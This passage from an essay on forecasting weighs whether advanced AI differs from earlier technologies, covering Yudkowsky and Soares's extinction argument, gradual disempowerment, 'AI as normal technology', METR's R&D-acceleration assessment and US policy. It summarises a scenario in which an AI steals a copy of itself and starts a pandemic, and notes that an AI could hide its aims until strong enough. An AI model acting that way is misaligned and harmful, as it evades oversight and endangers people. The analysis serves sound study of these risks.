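2. List the laws, prices and decisions that would move the outcome within that range.
3. For each important condition, give a probability that it will hold by a stated date, and a probability of the outcome if it does and if it doesn't.
4. When a condition is settled, revise the forecast and score the part that has come due.

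Driverless lorries can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If they cost less to run than lorries with drivers, they might still carry anything from none of a country's long-distance freight to nearly all of it. A forecaster asks whether they will carry at least a fifth of it in 2035, and judges that this depends mostly on whether parliament allows them on the road without a safety driver by the end of 2030. The forecaster puts the chance of that law at 40 per cent, and the chance of the lorries carrying a fifth or more at 60 per cent with the law and 5 per cent without it. Averaging over the two possibilities, as in the earlier formula for institutions, gives a forecast of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27. The forecast rises to 60 per cent if the law passes by the deadline and falls to 5 per cent if it doesn't.

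A minister who can influence the law will find the 60 and the 5 more useful than the 27. But the difference between the 60 and the 5 doesn't quite measure the law's effect. A parliament might pass the law because lorry firms were already keen to buy, and then some of the difference would come from the firms' enthusiasm.

Splitting a forecast into parts also shows where people disagree. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 thinks North Korea's regime has a 20 per cent chance of surviving and that, if it does, the country has a 90 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. A second forecaster puts the regime's survival at 90 per cent and the chance of a bomb, if it survives, at 20 per cent. Both arrive at an 18 per cent chance that the regime survives and gets the bomb, so they seem to agree even though they disagree about both parts.

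The regime survived, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Both forecasters had put the chance of this at 18 per cent, so each scores (0.18 − 1)² = 0.67, where lower is better. On survival alone, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.01. On whether a surviving regime would get the bomb, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.64. The first forecaster understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime, but this difference could not be seen from the combined figure. By the start of 2006, with the regime still in place, the first would have put the chance of a bomb close to 90 per cent, and would have been right.

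Hanson partly follows this method. He writes in *The Age of Em* that he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent whether or not they do. He deserves credit for separating the two figures, but he sets no date, and readers could easily disagree about whether the book had been useful, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecast.

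Forecasts for different dates should also be consistent with each other. If an event has a 10 per cent chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. In Tetlock's study, most people who gave an event a chance of 10 per cent or more within five years raised their figures for longer periods by too little. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to being consistent.

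## Whether advanced AI is an exception

The record of past forecasts comes from a world where institutions acted through people, a limitation that better scoring can't remove. Clerks collected taxes, censors read the posts they deleted, and soldiers decided whether to fire on a crowd. These people could bargain, strike or refuse an order, which is one reason the same technology had different effects in different countries. Some writers argue that advanced AI could do the work of all these people. If it could, earlier technologies are a misleading guide, because none could replace the people through whom a society decides how to use its machines.

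Few earlier technologies have largely determined outcomes as broad as who governs or who gets rich. AI could do so if it led to the same result whatever institutions a society had.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most extreme claim of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, which they define as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

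One objection is that nobody can know what a mind so much smarter than ours would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, with the example of the chess program Stockfish. Weaker players can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will win.

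This is a good defence of predicting an endpoint without knowing the path, and in chess one can measure how good. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The comparison therefore works only for an AI that is far stronger than everyone trying to stop it. A moderately superhuman AI might well lose.

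Stockfish also has a known goal, because its programmers chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will know a superintelligence's goals, because engineers train these systems instead of writing them line by line. The chess comparison then supports only the claim that the AI will achieve its goals, whatever they are. To conclude that humans will go extinct, they need a further premise that those goals will give the AI little reason to keep people alive, and chess provides no evidence for that.

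Chess players start with equal armies and are trying to beat each other, but an AI might have no quarrel with people, or it might start at a large disadvantage. A strong human player can usually beat Stockfish when the program starts without its queen. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about an AI called Sable, which overcomes its disadvantage by stealing a copy of itself, getting into biological laboratories and starting a pandemic. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, observes that people could have stopped Sable at each step, for example with better security at the company or the laboratories.

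### What would happen if someone built it

The claim in the book's title is conditional. To get a forecast from it, one also needs the probability that someone will build a superintelligence in the way the book describes:

P(built and everyone dies) = P(built) × P(everyone dies | built)

If the two probabilities on the right were 0.5 and 0.9, the product would be 0.45. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that his own chance of being killed by AI was 99.5 per cent. For the product to be that high, both probabilities must be at least 0.995, so Yudkowsky was almost certain about what companies and governments would do as well as what the machine would do.

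Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect that someone will build advanced AI. Companies are openly trying to, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it. But they also want governments to sign a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop the research, so they think people could still refuse the technology. Barnett and colleagues deny this. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the dominance assumption only to what happens after someone has built advanced AI.

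Kraus doubts even the conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but also left them craving ice cream. They think training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange wants. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause, test a system and change it. Developers could also use today's AI to help make later systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve the problem of making those systems safe would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

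Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Kraus most sharply about testing. Engineers can safely test only an AI that is too weak to kill them, and must then rely on those results when they build one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sharp difference between the AIs engineers test and the ones they build next, because if abilities grow in small steps, methods that worked on one generation may work on the next. Some danger would remain even then, since there would still be a first system strong enough to defeat humans, and an AI that was hiding its aims would have reason to behave well until it reached that point. But gradual progress would make tests on earlier systems much more informative.

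Events have partly tested the book's picture of the years before superintelligence. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time its training ends. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. In reality, a proof found with AI came in November 2026, when the European Union already had a law on AI and outside evaluators were examining some of the leading developers. These checks had large gaps, but people were paying more attention than in the story.

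### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control of their societies without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because governments and firms have always needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

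States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from its profits. AI could also run much of the police, the army and the courts. Governments might still hold elections, but they would have little to lose by ignoring the voters.

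Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, much as Dafoe argues for earlier technologies, even if no AI plots against anyone. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to one that didn't, and a state that did the same would fall behind its rivals.

A rough way to measure workers' leverage is to ask how much output would fall if all of them went on strike. The table uses the same production model as the earlier discussion of wages:

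| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when capital equals labour | Output lost after capital grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50% | 1% |

As long as machines need people for something essential, a strike stops all production, however many machines there are. Once machines no longer need people, workers' leverage shrinks as capital grows. In this model, when the elasticity is 2, their leverage shrinks even as their pay rises. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future, in which people get richer while losing influence over the economy.

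One remedy is to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on their taxes. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that governments can settle distribution after machines have taken over the work.

The evidence from oil is mixed, however. Norway has a great deal of oil money and has remained a democracy, so revenue that needs little labour doesn't always make a government unresponsive. But Norwegians still work, pay other taxes and staff their own police force. The outcome of protests such as those in Nepal and Iran has always depended partly on whether the people in the security forces would keep shooting, and automating those forces might remove that doubt.

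### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist much more strongly than accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' suggest. He complains that these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They also treat people as onlookers, although new machines have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the jobs AI threatens belong to skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

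Jedlička imagines a conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social insurance than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that results from people's expectations of AI before the technology arrives. A forecast of runaway AI could help prevent it by provoking resistance.

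Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but resistance often fails, and he admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and argue that AI could help a state predict unrest and shut it down. The disagreement is largely about timing. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, while the studios still needed them. A strike would have achieved much less after the studios had stopped needing writers.

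He also concedes that society could follow the path Kulveit and colleagues describe for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the people in charge. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they often have before. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of these futures is.

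### What confident forecasts assume about history

Both sides of that dispute assume that AI will become able to replace most people. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini ask what someone must believe to be certain of this. They identify three assumptions that technical knowledge alone can't establish:

- People can build a non-biological intelligence and recognise it when they have.
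- Very long stretches of history are a good guide to the future.
- Technical progress will go on accelerating.

The assumption about non-biological intelligence matters less than it did when the paper was written in January 2025. AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Whether that counts as genuine intelligence makes little difference to an employer or to a forecast about society, for which it is enough to know what machines can do.

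The two assumptions about history are harder to defend. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general law of acceleration, and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of relying too heavily on curves that level off. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted such a curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that use would settle at about 72 per cent. It has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States.

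Fisher and Severini also worry that the belief that AI is inevitable helps make it so, because companies and states that expect it will race to get it first. Jedlička expects the same belief to provoke resistance. Both could happen at once, with investors speeding up development and voters opposing it, so nobody can tell from the belief alone whether it will speed up AI or slow it down.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

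Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades. They call it "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they don't mean that it is unimportant. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they place it alongside electricity, the car and the internet.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, in which society takes it up. In an example from Jotwell, a legal review site, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation. He also warns that a model's test results don't show whether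 products based on it are useful.

Historical evidence supports this view well. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. AT&T took even longer to replace its telephone operators. Regulators and customers have reason to move more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. If AI spreads that slowly, legislatures will have time to write laws, workers to retrain, and people to decide how much authority to give machines.

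Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this position and are expanding the argument into a book due in 2027. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they address common misunderstandings and explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI soon automates AI research.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI could have a gradual impact and still be unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because electric motors also spread slowly but could not have replaced the officials who regulated them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI to spread quickly. It would also fit a decline in human influence that took fifty years, though slower diffusion would give people time to prevent the decline if they acted.

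### How fast AI was improving in 2026

The most direct evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

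The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more researchers would have to get done to double the pace of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose more computing power and better methods each normally contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. To raise the total from two units to four, methods must contribute three. Better methods require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally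 and experiments can't speed up, researchers must get 3² = 9 times as much done. Cotra allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

This arithmetic also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A tenfold gain in what researchers could do led to only a twofold gain in progress, because other inputs did not keep up. Most of the economy has more obstacles of this kind than a software laboratory does, including buildings, regulators and customers who dislike change. On the other hand, Anthropic seems to have reorganised its own work around AI within a few years, which suggests that diffusion can be fast where a firm controls most of what it needs.

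Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A small calculation shows how sensitive this is. At double speed, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If the speed doubled again after each such step, the next steps would take 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the series would add up to only twelve months:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

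If the speed rose by 20 per cent after each step instead, the series would add up to three years. If it stayed at double the old speed, the sum would grow without limit. Real progress can't become infinite, since chips and electricity would run short, but the gain per step determines whether governments have months or decades. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One year of data from one company is too little to show how large each gain will be.

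The assessment measured invention, and only on tasks with clear answers. It is strong evidence against the view that AI research itself would soon slow down, but much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals, courts and ministries will hand over their work to AI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor forecast.

### Rules that nobody has settled yet

American AI policy is still unsettled at the end of 2026. Six companies agreed that September, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. The value of the audits will depend heavily on what those standards require and what happens to a company that fails.

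Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That delay would matter little if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, but the law would come too late if progress doubled in speed at every step, as in the calculation above.

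Nobody can deduce from the abilities of a language model which of these bills will pass. Someone who thinks AI is an exception can reply that which ones pass makes no difference, because competition will make any of them ineffective. People can test that claim while they still run the companies and the governments.

### Evidence that would separate the views

One test is whether a rule changes how companies behave. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November,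 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If the company now slows down while its rivals don't, that would be evidence that people can still choose. Carrying on much as before would suggest that competition is stronger, but this would be weak evidence because competition can easily override a voluntary policy. A law that bound every developer in a large market would be a better test.

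Researchers could also track how much institutions still need people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and AI's share of national income. Researchers could add the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how far a police force or army could operate if its staff refused to work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive to voters as institutions need people less, even in well-established democracies. If governments in some countries stayed responsive anyway, those countries' laws and habits would be the reason.

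Comparisons between countries would help most in judging whether advanced AI is an exception. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of human influence that is "global and permanent", while Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge. If all three had similar AI for decades but still differed in who owned it, who shared the income and whether protest changed policy, AI would look much more like earlier technologies. A few years of difference would be weak evidence, because countries that are slowly converging can still differ for a long time.

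Waiting for a clear answer also carries a risk that it didn't carry with the telephone or the canal. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the most convincing evidence would come only after people had lost the power to act on it.
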